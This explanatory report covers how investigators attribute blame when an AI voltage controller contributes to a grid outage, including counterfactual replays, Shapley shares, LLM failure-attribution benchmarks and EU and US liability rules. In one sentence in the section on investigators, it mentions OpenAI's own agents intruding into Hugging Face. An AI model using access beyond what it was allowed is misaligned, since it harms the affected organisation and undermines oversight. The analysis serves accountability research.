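When software can't be replayed exactly, investigators can run it many times and count how often each command appears. If the harmful command appears in 30 of 100 replays, its true rate is probably between about 21% and 40%, which makes it a regular risk of the policy. Only the log can show which random choice the controller made on the day of the failure.

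Missing state causes a different error. The controller in the earlier example corrects its previous command by 30 Mvar per kilovolt, and it went from +100 to +40 Mvar. An investigator who doesn't know the previous command and starts the replay from zero gets −60 Mvar instead of +40, which looks like an execution fault. Feeding the controller an hour of earlier readings doesn't help, because it keeps adding to its starting value and never corrects the 100 Mvar error.

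The grid model can also be wrong. If the real grid's voltage responds by 0.07 kilovolts per Mvar, this controller multiplies each deviation by 1 − 30 × 0.07, or −1.1, so the voltage swings grow. If the investigator's model uses a response of 0.06, the multiplier is −0.8 and the simulated swings die away, so investigators could wrongly clear the controller because of a model error of about 14%. They can run the simulation over the whole plausible range, say 0.055 to 0.075, and report that the swings grow only above about 0.067. Engineers can then use other evidence about the strength of the grid that day to check whether the response was above that threshold.

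A model must reproduce the actual outage, but that alone doesn't show that it is accurate. Engineers can often match one set of recorded curves by adjusting several unknown values in different ways, and the resulting models may give different results when the controller is removed. Reproducing other events from the same week, in which the controller behaved differently, is a stronger test.

### Dividing 600 megawatts among three factors

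Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blackout cuts off 600 megawatts of customer demand and investigators identify three contributing factors. N is a network outage, the loss of a line that weakened the grid. C is the AI controller operating the equipment, compared with leaving the equipment at its last setting. A is false data, a wrong voltage reading. The investigators simulate every combination of these factors.

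| Factors present | Lost load |
|---|---|
| None | 0 MW |
| N | 100 MW |
| C | 0 MW |
| A | 0 MW |
| N and C | 400 MW |
| N and A | 100 MW |
| C and A | 300 MW |
| N, C and A | 600 MW |

The false data can cause harm only if a controller acts on it. The controller does no harm on an intact grid with good data, but it overreacts when the grid is weak and makes bad choices when the data is false.

The but-for test removes one factor at a time from the full set and measures how far the loss falls from 600 megawatts. Without the line outage (N) the loss is 300 megawatts, so N accounts for 300. Without the controller (C) it is 100, so C accounts for 500. Without the false data (A) it is 400, so A accounts for 200. These add up to 1,000 megawatts, which is more than the total loss. The sum is too high because some of the loss happened only when two or three factors were present together, and the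 test counts that part in full for each of them.

Shapley shares avoid this. The investigator adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the loss.

| Order of arrival | N adds | C adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, C, A | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| N, A, C | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C, N, A | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| C, A, N | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| A, N, C | 100 | 500 | 0 |
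| A, C, N | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Average | about 217 | about 267 | about 117 |

The averages add up to 600 megawatts. SHAP does the same calculation with a controller's inputs instead of the causes of an outage. The calculation uses the orders to divide up joint effects, and they are unrelated to the sequence in which events happened.

An engineer deciding what to repair needs the but-for figures, which show that removing the controller alone would have saved 500 megawatts. Someone dividing a fixed total needs shares that add up to it, as Shapley shares do, but those shares don't predict what any repair would achieve.

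Shapley shares also depend on how the investigator lists the factors. Suppose the investigator splits the false data into two factors, a frozen instrument and a missing alarm for frozen readings, both of which were needed for the data to do harm. The controller's share of the same outage then falls from 267 to 225 megawatts, and the network's rises from 217 to 225. A company with a stake in the result could argue for a longer or shorter list. The controller's but-for figure stays at 500 megawatts either way.

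Each added factor doubles the number of simulations, from eight for three factors to 1,024 for ten. If each simulation has its own modelling error, giving each factor's share to the nearest megawatt implies far more precision than the evidence supports.

### What would have run instead?

The 500 megawatts attributed to the controller come from a comparison with equipment left at its last setting. That may not be a realistic alternative, because without the AI controller the grid company would probably have kept its older one, which followed written rules.

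Suppose a replay shows that the older controller would have lost 450 megawatts with the same line outage and false reading. The AI controller's but-for figure is now 600 − 450, or 150 megawatts. The figure changed because the comparison changed, while the AI controller's behaviour in the outage stayed the same. Most of the loss would have occurred with either controller.

The Shapley shares also change. If the entry for N and A rises from 100 to 450 megawatts and the other entries stay the same, the controller's share falls to 150, the network's rises to 275 and the false data's rises to 175. In practice, the investigator would also have to simulate the older controller in the other three combinations that lack the AI controller, which might change those losses too.

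The right comparison depends on the purpose. Comparing the AI controller with the older one shows how much the company's decision to adopt AI harmed its customers that day. Comparing it with a well-designed controller that checks for frozen readings, which might have avoided any loss, shows how much of the loss was preventable. An investigator should choose the substitute before seeing the results, or report several, because the choice can more than triple the AI controller's apparent contribution.

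### Backup causes and harm without a faulty step

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outage. Suppose the capacitor bank pushes the voltage over its limit at 15:02:10.7 and disconnects 300 megawatts of customer load, but a faulty transformer control nearby would have done the same three seconds later. Removing either cause alone would not have prevented the outage, so each has a but-for figure of zero.

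Shapley shares assign 150 megawatts each to the capacitor bank and the transformer control. This is more sensible, but it still treats the transformer control as if it had acted, and the sequence of events shows that it never did. An investigator can also ask the narrower question of whether the wind farm would have disconnected at that moment without the capacitor bank. It would not have, so the capacitor bank was the actual cause. The transformer control is still a danger and needs repair.

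Safety checks and human approvals raise a similar problem, which research on failures among AI agents handles in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed, but acknowledges that several steps in one failure can meet this test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was meant to catch a mistake and missed it, the paper assigns the failure to that component.

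The first definition selects the false reading, frozen at 385 kilovolts. The second selects the safety check that let the command through, or the operator who accepted it 2.3 seconds later, if either had the job of spotting false readings. Both are reasonable descriptions of the event, and both lead to a useful repair.

A failure can occur even when no step is faulty. Suppose 30 small battery plants regulate the voltage at one substation, and each subtracts 1.5 Mvar from its previous command for every kilovolt of excess voltage. If each Mvar changes the voltage by 0.05 kV, one plant acting alone would reduce a deviation by 7.5% a step. All 30 together multiply it by 1 − 30 × 0.075, or −1.25, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 25% at every step.

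Removing any one plant leaves a multiplier of −1.175, and the swings still grow, so each plant has a but-for figure of zero. Each plant also appears harmless when investigators test it alone. They would have to remove four plants before the swings began to shrink. The cause is the combined strength of the plants' response, which may not appear in any single company's records.

Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond any one organisation's controls. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) goes further, claiming that when several agents depart from the intended outcome, nobody can trace this afterwards to a specific decision about how to combine them. That is too pessimistic for the 30 batteries. An investigator who can simulate all of them together will find the cause by varying how many are connected,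 and can then ask who approved connecting the thirtieth. This would be much harder if the plants' policies were secret or kept learning after the event.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a single software agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame. It describes classifying failures by the connection between components where the fault began and by which component needs repair. Such a scheme would suit the batteries better than a list of suspects would, because the repair is a shared limit on their combined response.

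### How well software finds the faulty step

Reading thousands of log entries is slow, so researchers are testing whether language models can find the decisive error for them. The standard test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on tasks such as web research. None of the runs involves a power grid. The 126 shorter runs average about nine steps, and the 58 longer ones average about 29. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

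*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that when the test appeared in 2025, the best methods found the right step in 25.5% of one group and 8.8% of the other. The table gives results published in October 2026. Zheng and colleagues asked leading models directly for the answer. Liao and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, trace how errors spread through each log. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model together with the software around it.

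| Method | Source | Short runs: agent / step | Long runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Liao and colleagues | 29% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 62% / 46% | 79% / 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |
| Error tracing with GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 67% / 50% | 74% / 33% |
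| Small trained model | Su and colleagues | 62% / 45% | 68% / 29% |

Liao and colleagues claim the best step accuracy so far, but newer models do about as well when asked a plain question. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If so, one more correct answer on the 28 longer runs would add about 3.6 points.

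The software is better at identifying the agent than the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives an extreme case in which GPT-4o identified the right agent in 60% of the longer runs but the right step in only 7%, so it often chose the right agent and the wrong action. Some wrong answers are still close to the right step. *DeFA* (2026) reports a method that found the exact step in 27% of cases and came within three steps of it in 61%. That would narrow the search in a log of 100 steps but would help little in a run of nine.

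More complete records make the step that caused a failure easier to find. Chen and colleagues built a second test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures, and kept the instructions and messages that each agent received as well as its outputs. One method found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, compared with 17% with outputs alone. Letting the software rerun the system from a suspected step raised the score to 33%, a modest gain for a much more resource-intensive procedure. In all these tests, the software was also given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the scores were 26% from the full record and 28% with reruns.

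Errors whose effects appear late are the hardest to trace. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the software found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but 8% of those in the first third. An investigator looking for an instrument that froze an hour before an outage would face the same difficulty.

The scores also depend on labels that may be wrong or incomplete. The experts who labelled Who&When judged what would have happened if a step had been different, and nobody reran the systems to check. Liao and colleagues' method similarly relies on a language model's judgement. A high score therefore shows agreement with experts, which is useful. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)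 lets experts mark several steps in one failure and grades the software's written reasons. However, another language model does the grading, partly by how closely the reasons match human judgement, so a persuasive wrong reason could score well.

A larger test, Who&When Pro, uses reruns to establish the cause. Its designers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. In Su and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 72% of these cases, compared with 11% and 12% on the two parts of Who&When.

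Much of that improvement may come from the inserted errors, which can leave traces that natural errors don't. Xu and Gao found that in one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, without using what the reasoning said. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

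The mix of failures in a test can decide which method wins. On a third dataset, a simple word-counting program tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The program scored 66% on inserted errors and 20% on natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% and 55%. Real outages are natural failures, so a grid company choosing diagnostic software should ask for its score on those alone. Otherwise, a vendor that trained its product on simulated controller faults could report an excellent result that has little to do with diagnosis.

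Even the best of these tools miss the decisive step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones, but they can still suggest where an investigator should start a replay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the software's proposed attribution separately from the one a person signs, and cautions that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make their answer reliable.

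## Who is held responsible when the cause is uncertain?

Even after an investigator has signed off on a cause, people can still disagree about who should answer for the outage, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Causal contribution is the factual question of whether a party's act or omission made a difference to the failure. A breach of duty is a departure from what a law, a standard, a contract or ordinary care required. Legal liability means a court or regulator can make a party pay. Moral blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently.

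A party can be at fault for a blackout without being legally liable to someone injured in it. Courts accepted that the grid company Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent in a 1977 blackout in New York City, which involved conventional equipment. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against the company by a tenant who had fallen on a dark basement staircase. It held that the company owed him no duty because his landlord was its customer for the lighting there.

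### One outage and six parties

Suppose in April 2028 the voltage reading at a 400-kilovolt substation freezes at 385 kilovolts while the true voltage is 416. The AI controller proposes connecting a capacitor bank, and an operator accepts after 2.3 seconds. The voltage passes 420 kilovolts, a wind farm disconnects, and 20,000 customers lose power for six hours.

Investigators learn that the grid company had not installed a supplier update that rejects frozen readings. The model developer had included few sunny afternoons in the policy's training data. The wind farm's protection device was set lower than the connection rules allow. An intruder had been in the substation's network that week, but the logs that would show whether the intruder froze the reading are missing.

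| Party | Causal contribution | Possible breach of duty | Possible liability | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accepted the command | Skipped a required check, if there was one | Usually falls on the employer | Little, if the screen showed only 385 kV |
| Grid company | Left the update uninstalled | Failed to keep the voltage within limits | To the regulator, and to some customers | Depends on why it waited |
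| Controller supplier | Sold a controller that trusted a frozen reading | Broke its contract or a product-safety rule | To injured people, if the product was defective | Greater if it knew of the weakness |
| Model developer | Trained the policy on too few relevant cases | Broke its contract with the supplier | To injured people, as maker of a component | Depends on whether it disclosed the gap |
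| Plant owner | Its wind farm disconnected early | Broke the connection rules | To the regulator, perhaps to the grid company | Depends on who chose the setting |
| Intruder | May have frozen the reading | Committed a crime by breaking in | To those harmed, if anyone can find the intruder | High, whatever the effect |

The plant owner breached a duty by setting the wrong voltage limit, even if the voltage would have reached the correct limit a second later and the outage would have happened anyway. Refusing the command would have prevented the outage, but the operator may have followed every instruction and so breached no duty. Causal shares like those calculated earlier would not settle either case, because they measure effects, not whether someone breached a duty.

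### Duties in the United States

If the substation were in the United States, the regulator would focus mainly on the grid company and the plant owner. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. Congress added the section after the 2003 blackout, when NERC's rules were still voluntary. Penalties can now exceed $1 million per violation per day.

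These duties mostly concern results. NERC's standard VAR-001, for example, requires companies that operate the transmission network to set voltage schedules and arrange enough reactive power to meet them. The company has the same duty whether a person, a written program or a learned policy switches the capacitor bank, and it can't meet that duty by showing that it bought a reputable controller.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that sector regulators' rules typically apply to the owners and operators of equipment, not to the companies that supply it. The same suppliers sell control systems to all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical, and only a few of those sectors have a regulator. According to the briefing, owners depend on the products being reasonably free from defects, but its list of regulators includes none with general authority over the suppliers.

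A grid company that has paid a penalty can try to recover its losses from the supplier only as far as their contract or general law allows. NERC's standard on supply-chain risk, CIP-013, requires grid companies to consider cybersecurity when they buy certain control systems, but it does not cover the contract's terms or the supplier's performance. Many industrial contracts cap the supplier's liability and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue. If the cap in the hypothetical case were the price of the controller, the grid company would bear nearly all of a large loss even if the policy were entirely at fault.

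Holding the grid company responsible has a practical basis, since the company decides where to install a controller and how much authority to give it. The briefing's working group, which consisted largely of suppliers, had an interest in making this point. But the arrangement works poorly when the company is answerable for the controller's policy and cannot inspect it.

### When European law treats a controller as high-risk

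The EU's AI Act places duties directly on suppliers, but only for some systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that listed EU product laws require an outside body to assess. The second applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, unless the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity.

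Most of the argument is therefore about what counts as a "safety component". Under the amended definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, add that the provider determines the intended purpose. They also exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation.

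A supplier could describe the voltage controller as a tool for reducing energy losses, which would make it sound like performance optimisation. A regulator could reply that a controller able to push a 400-kilovolt substation past its limit endangers property when it fails, however it is marketed. The second part of the definition supports the regulator's argument, but it is less clear how far a court would let the recital narrow the definition.

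The European Commission's draft examples about electricity mostly concern AI systems that give advice. A demand forecast isn't high-risk if separate systems handle the core safety functions. A tool that warns the control room of a likely outage isn't high-risk either, because it doesn't act by itself and is one precaution among several. The Commission also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances that people supervise, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. By this reasoning, Jim's charging forecast probably wouldn't be high-risk, and neither would California's Genie if it were used in Europe.

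None of the draft's electricity examples is a controller that moves a switch. The closest comparison is from road traffic, where the draft says that a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights has a direct impact on safety, while an analytics tool that triggers no changes itself does not. The voltage controller resembles the system that adjusts the lights, especially in closed-loop mode. But the draft also describes an AI system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as an additional safety component that, like an emergency button, isn't needed to manage the bridge. A supplier could use this example to argue that a controller the grid relies on every day is part of normal operation and so not a safety component.

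McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", because a system must meet several conditions at once. Until the guidelines are final and a court has tested them, a grid company would be unwise to assume that its controller does or does not meet those conditions.

The European Union's regulation postpones the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include electricity supply. For AI in products covered by the listed product laws, the requirements start on 2 August 2028. The later date could apply to a power-station boiler's safety device that uses machine learning, if pressure-equipment law required an outside assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same two dates from the amended Article 113.

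A controller that is already on sale can stay exempt from the new requirements for much longer. If the supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the controller in the hypothetical case first went on sale in February 2027, it would be exempt in April 2028, including from the Act's logging duty, and so would an identical unit sold in 2030. The recital doesn't specify whether retraining the policy counts as a significant design change. That may be the most important question for a learned controller, because retraining can alter every command without changing the product's drawings.

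### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days for such a disruption of critical infrastructure.

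The threshold can be met while the cause is still uncertain. A provider can't wait for a finished investigation, but its first report may be incomplete. A grid company that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the hypothetical case, a supplier that retrained the policy before informing the authorities could breach that rule, even if it was trying to make the grid safer.

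Customers got their power back after six hours, so a supplier could argue that the disruption wasn't "irreversible" and that the two-day limit doesn't apply. If somebody was seriously hurt or expensive equipment burned out, the incident would still qualify under another heading.

The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on. It makes an exception for the infrastructure uses in Annex III, so reports about grid controllers go to national authorities. The postponement covers the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, though it doesn't name Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. On its face, then, the duty doesn't apply to grid controllers before December 2027.

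### Claims for defective software

A person hurt in the outage needs a different law, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

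The European Union directive's definition of a product includes software. Under its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an old controller, the controller in effect becomes a new product on the day of the change. A controller sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules in 2028 without being replaced.

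In the hypothetical case, the supplier could count as a manufacturer, and so could the model developer, because it made a component. The grid company would also count if it had developed the controller for its own use, or if it had substantially modified the supplier's version and put it back into service. When more than one party is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the liable parties then divide the cost among themselves. A contract can't reduce what the injured person receives.

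The directive covers only certain claimants and losses, however.

| Loss in the outage | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A resident breaks a hip on a dark staircase | Covered, including lost earnings |
| A family's freezer burns out | Covered |
| A self-employed baker's oven, used only for work, burns out | Not covered |
| A freelancer loses a day's income but suffers no injury or damage | Not covered |
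| A factory loses a day's production | Not covered, because a company is not a natural person |
| The grid company's transformer fails | Not covered, for the same reason |

Much of the cost of a large blackout is lost business, so most of it would fall outside the directive and depend on contracts and national law. Even the resident has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The supplier's update doesn't by itself prove the earlier version was defective, because the directive doesn't treat a better product as sufficient proof.

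### Help with missing proof

The injured resident can't inspect a neural network, so the directive shifts part of the work to the supplier. Once the resident presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the supplier to present digital evidence in a form that people can understand. The supplier can also ask for evidence from the resident.

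Courts must then presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

According to the recitals, the second situation includes a product that lacks a legally required means of logging. That would help the resident only if a law required the controller to have one. The AI Act's logging requirement would not apply, because the controller went on sale in February 2027.

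If the resident has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the resident shows that it is likely but, because the case is complex, faces excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. According to the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works inside. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

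The intruder's involvement doesn't reduce the supplier's liability, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage. The supplier also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from software still within the supplier's control. The supplier's best argument may be that the owner didn't install the security update, since under the recitals manufacturers shouldn't be liable for missing updates in that case. That argument is weaker if the original version was already unsafe when it was sold.

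A manufacturer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer can't plead its own ignorance. This defence matters particularly for learned controllers, because a manufacturer could argue that no known test would have revealed how the controller behaves with one particular combination of voltage, forecast and demand. The directive lets countries remove the defence within limits, so liability may vary across Europe.

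### Is anyone to blame for what a controller learned?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The developer writes the learning procedure, but the behaviour comes later from data, and the user doesn't write it either. If neither of them can predict the behaviour, blaming them for it would be unfair.

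The argument has some force in the hypothetical case. The model developer didn't choose to connect a capacitor bank at 416 kilovolts, and nobody at the grid company knew that the policy would do so. An engineer who had written the same instruction as a rule could have read it back.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether such a gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. People decide whether to deploy a system they can't predict, how much authority it gets, who supervises it and when to update it. For the grid company to be responsible, it was enough that it could foresee a controller receiving a frozen reading, which is an ordinary event in a substation, even if it couldn't foresee the particular command. The company also had an update that dealt with frozen readings but hadn't installed it.

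The main question is whether foreseeing a general kind of harm is enough for blame. In other fields it often is. An owner whose dog has bitten before is to blame for leaving the gate open, even though they can't predict which visitor it will bite. This comparison works best when the danger is known, and less well when a control policy passed every reasonable test and then failed in a situation nobody had imagined.

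Blame can disappear when decisions are spread over many organisations, whether or not the controllers are learned. Nobody may deserve much blame for the failure in which 30 battery plants together destabilised one substation, and none of their controllers was learned. A grid company could prevent this gap by making one person responsible for approving the plants' combined response.

European law addresses who must pay for harm without deciding who is morally to blame. Under the recitals to the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A supplier can treat this liability as a business cost, and can owe compensation for an outage even if none of its staff deserve blame.

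### Does the nearest operator absorb the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can be blamed for failures even when they had little control over the system. She compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

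A fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, which did involve learned software, gives partial support. A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she had some control and failed to use it. Federal accident investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, but only the driver was convicted of a crime.

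The large grid failures support Elish's argument less than one might expect. The inquiry into the 2003 blackout, which involved conventional software, faulted FirstEnergy as well as its operators, and the dispute over the Iberian blackout is between companies. Both blackouts were very large and had formal inquiries with the time and authority to look beyond the control room.

Her claim fits first impressions and small internal inquiries better. Staff at the Polish heat plant, which also used conventional equipment, at first blamed a contractor for what an attacker had done. In the invented case of Jim's charging station, the inquiry listed his decision among its findings but didn't explain the wrong forecast. Companies seldom publish disciplinary decisions, so cases where an operator quietly took the blame are the hardest to count.

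Human approval can make the problem worse. If the grid company in the hypothetical case treats the operator's click as the decisive act, it will retrain the operator and leave the frozen instrument in place. An investigator can help avoid this by asking what a competent colleague would have done with the same screen and workload. If almost everyone would have accepted the command, the approval step offered little protection, and the fault lies with those who designed it or relied on it.

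### Who should pay when the records are gone?

Most claims between companies depend on fault or contract. To win a claim based on fault, the claimant has to prove that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making such claims easier in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In the earlier Bayesian example, the invented probabilities with the logs missing were 17% for a network failure, 37% for a controller fault and 46% for an attack. If a court requires each claim to be more likely than not, the claimant loses against everybody because none of them exceeds 50%, even though one of the three explanations is true. Many European courts require a higher standard of proof than this.

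Under strict liability, the basis of the product directive, claimants don't have to show that the supplier was careless. This makes claims easier and gives suppliers a reason to test beyond the ordinary standard of care. But a careful supplier pays as much as a careless one, and may respond by charging more or keeping useful software off the market. Strict liability also doesn't remove uncertainty about the cause. A controller fault is still only 37% likely, and the directive sets no percentage at which a causal link becomes "likely" enough for its fallback presumption.

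The third option is to hold missing evidence against whoever controlled it. Suppose the supplier keeps the logs on its own servers. If complete logs showed no unexplained login, the probability of a controller fault would rise to 64%, and the supplier would probably lose. Without the logs, the probability is 37%, and the supplier would probably win. A supplier that suspects its own software is therefore better off if the logs disappear. A court could remove that advantage by presuming a controller fault whenever the supplier had lost the logs. The same rule would have put pressure on the Spanish plant owners who told the panel they had no recordings.

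Such a rule could be unfair to a company whose logs were erased by an intruder, as happened in Poland. The company should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that it had kept a second copy in separately controlled storage or had taken other reasonable care. The rule should also cover only records that the company had a duty to keep. Otherwise, any missing file could be used against it.

The problem is harder when the party that lost the evidence isn't the party being sued. If the injured resident sues the supplier but the grid company held the logs, the supplier has nothing to disclose, so the directive's first presumption doesn't apply. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The burden would work better if it fell on whoever held the logs, so that the grid company had to account for missing logs whether or not it was the defendant.

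Companies can arrange much of this themselves. A contract for an AI controller could state who keeps each record, for how long, and what the other side may assume if a record goes missing. The contract would bind only the companies that signed it, so it would not help the resident. But it would give each company a reason to protect the logs before anyone knows whose case the logs will support.

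## Who can investigate independently, and with what access?

If everyone investigating an outage works for a company with money at stake, the other companies have little reason to accept the findings. An investigator is independent if the parties don't control its funding, don't choose its members, can't withhold evidence from it and can't stop it from publishing. Few investigators meet all of these conditions. Access is especially important with an AI controller, because an investigator who can't run the model may have to rely on the supplier's account of what the model did.

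### Four kinds of investigator

The table compares a grid company's own review with the panel that investigated the Iberian blackout, the US energy regulator FERC, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent US agency that investigates accidents.

| Investigator | Funding and appointment | Power to compel evidence | Access to a supplier's model | Who decides to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
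| Grid company | The company | Only over its own staff and records | Whatever its contract allows | The company |
| Sector panel | Grid companies and regulators supply the experts | Affected grid companies must report, but others held data back | Depends on consent or help from a government | The panel |
| FERC | The president appoints its members, and industry fees cover its costs | Subpoenas | Can demand records, but a right to run the model is less certain | FERC |
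| NTSB | The government funds it and appoints its members | Subpoenas | Can test equipment from transport accidents, but does not cover power grids | The NTSB |

A company's own review can start at once, with engineers who know the equipment, but it is the least independent kind of investigation. OpenAI, for example, wrote the technical report on its own agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. American grid companies have some reason to be candid. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), penalties under NERC's guidelines depend partly on whether a company reported its own violation, cooperated with investigators or tried to conceal anything. That incentive is weaker if the controller caused an outage without breaking a reliability rule.

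The Iberian panel had a legal mandate and leaders from companies that the blackout hadn't affected, but it struggled to get data. ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter sent to the Spanish energy minister a month after the event, says the panel had asked Red Eléctrica to help it obtain data from generators and local network companies. Red Eléctrica reported that these companies were reluctant to share it because of confidentiality requirements, so ENTSO-E asked the minister to step in. The panel had therefore relied on one party to the dispute to pass on its request to the others. In October 2025, when some data was still missing, ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe* (2025) quoted Klaus Kaschnitz, who presented the panel's first report, on "significant difficulties" in getting good data.

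The companies may have had real duties of confidentiality. If so, a subpoena would have helped even those willing to share information, because a company that discloses information under a legal order has a defence if a customer or supplier complains.

FERC can investigate under the Federal Power Act, but a regulator can have a stake in the outcome. After a blackout like Spain's, in which gaps in the rules played a part, a regulator may have to criticise rules it wrote or approved. Witnesses may also say less to a body that can fine them.

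The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, can't fine anyone and doesn't write the rules. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by helping. Manufacturers can take part in its fact-finding, but not through their lawyers or insurers. Such a body can also investigate outside transport. In 2021 the Dutch Safety Board reported on security flaws in software from the company Citrix. A board devoted only to power grids might have too little work between blackouts to keep good staff, so a country would probably do better to extend an existing board's remit to cover them.

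Until a country does that, a regulator can hire an outside team. In September 2023, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, chose NorthStar Consulting Group to audit two utilities, NYSEG and RG&E. It released the results in May 2025 (Miller, 2025, *NYSEG And RG&E Audit Alleges Multiple Violations*). That audit wasn't about AI, but the commission rather than the companies chose the auditor and decided whether to publish the results. The process took 20 months, so an auditor of an AI controller would need to secure the records long before the report was due.

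### Which laws reach the supplier's model?

Utility regulators have authority over grid companies, but the model may be on a supplier's servers. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act goes further by letting national authorities demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also obtain its source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests haven't been enough. The controller in the April 2028 example goes on sale before the high-risk requirements take effect, so Article 74 probably wouldn't give authorities this access.

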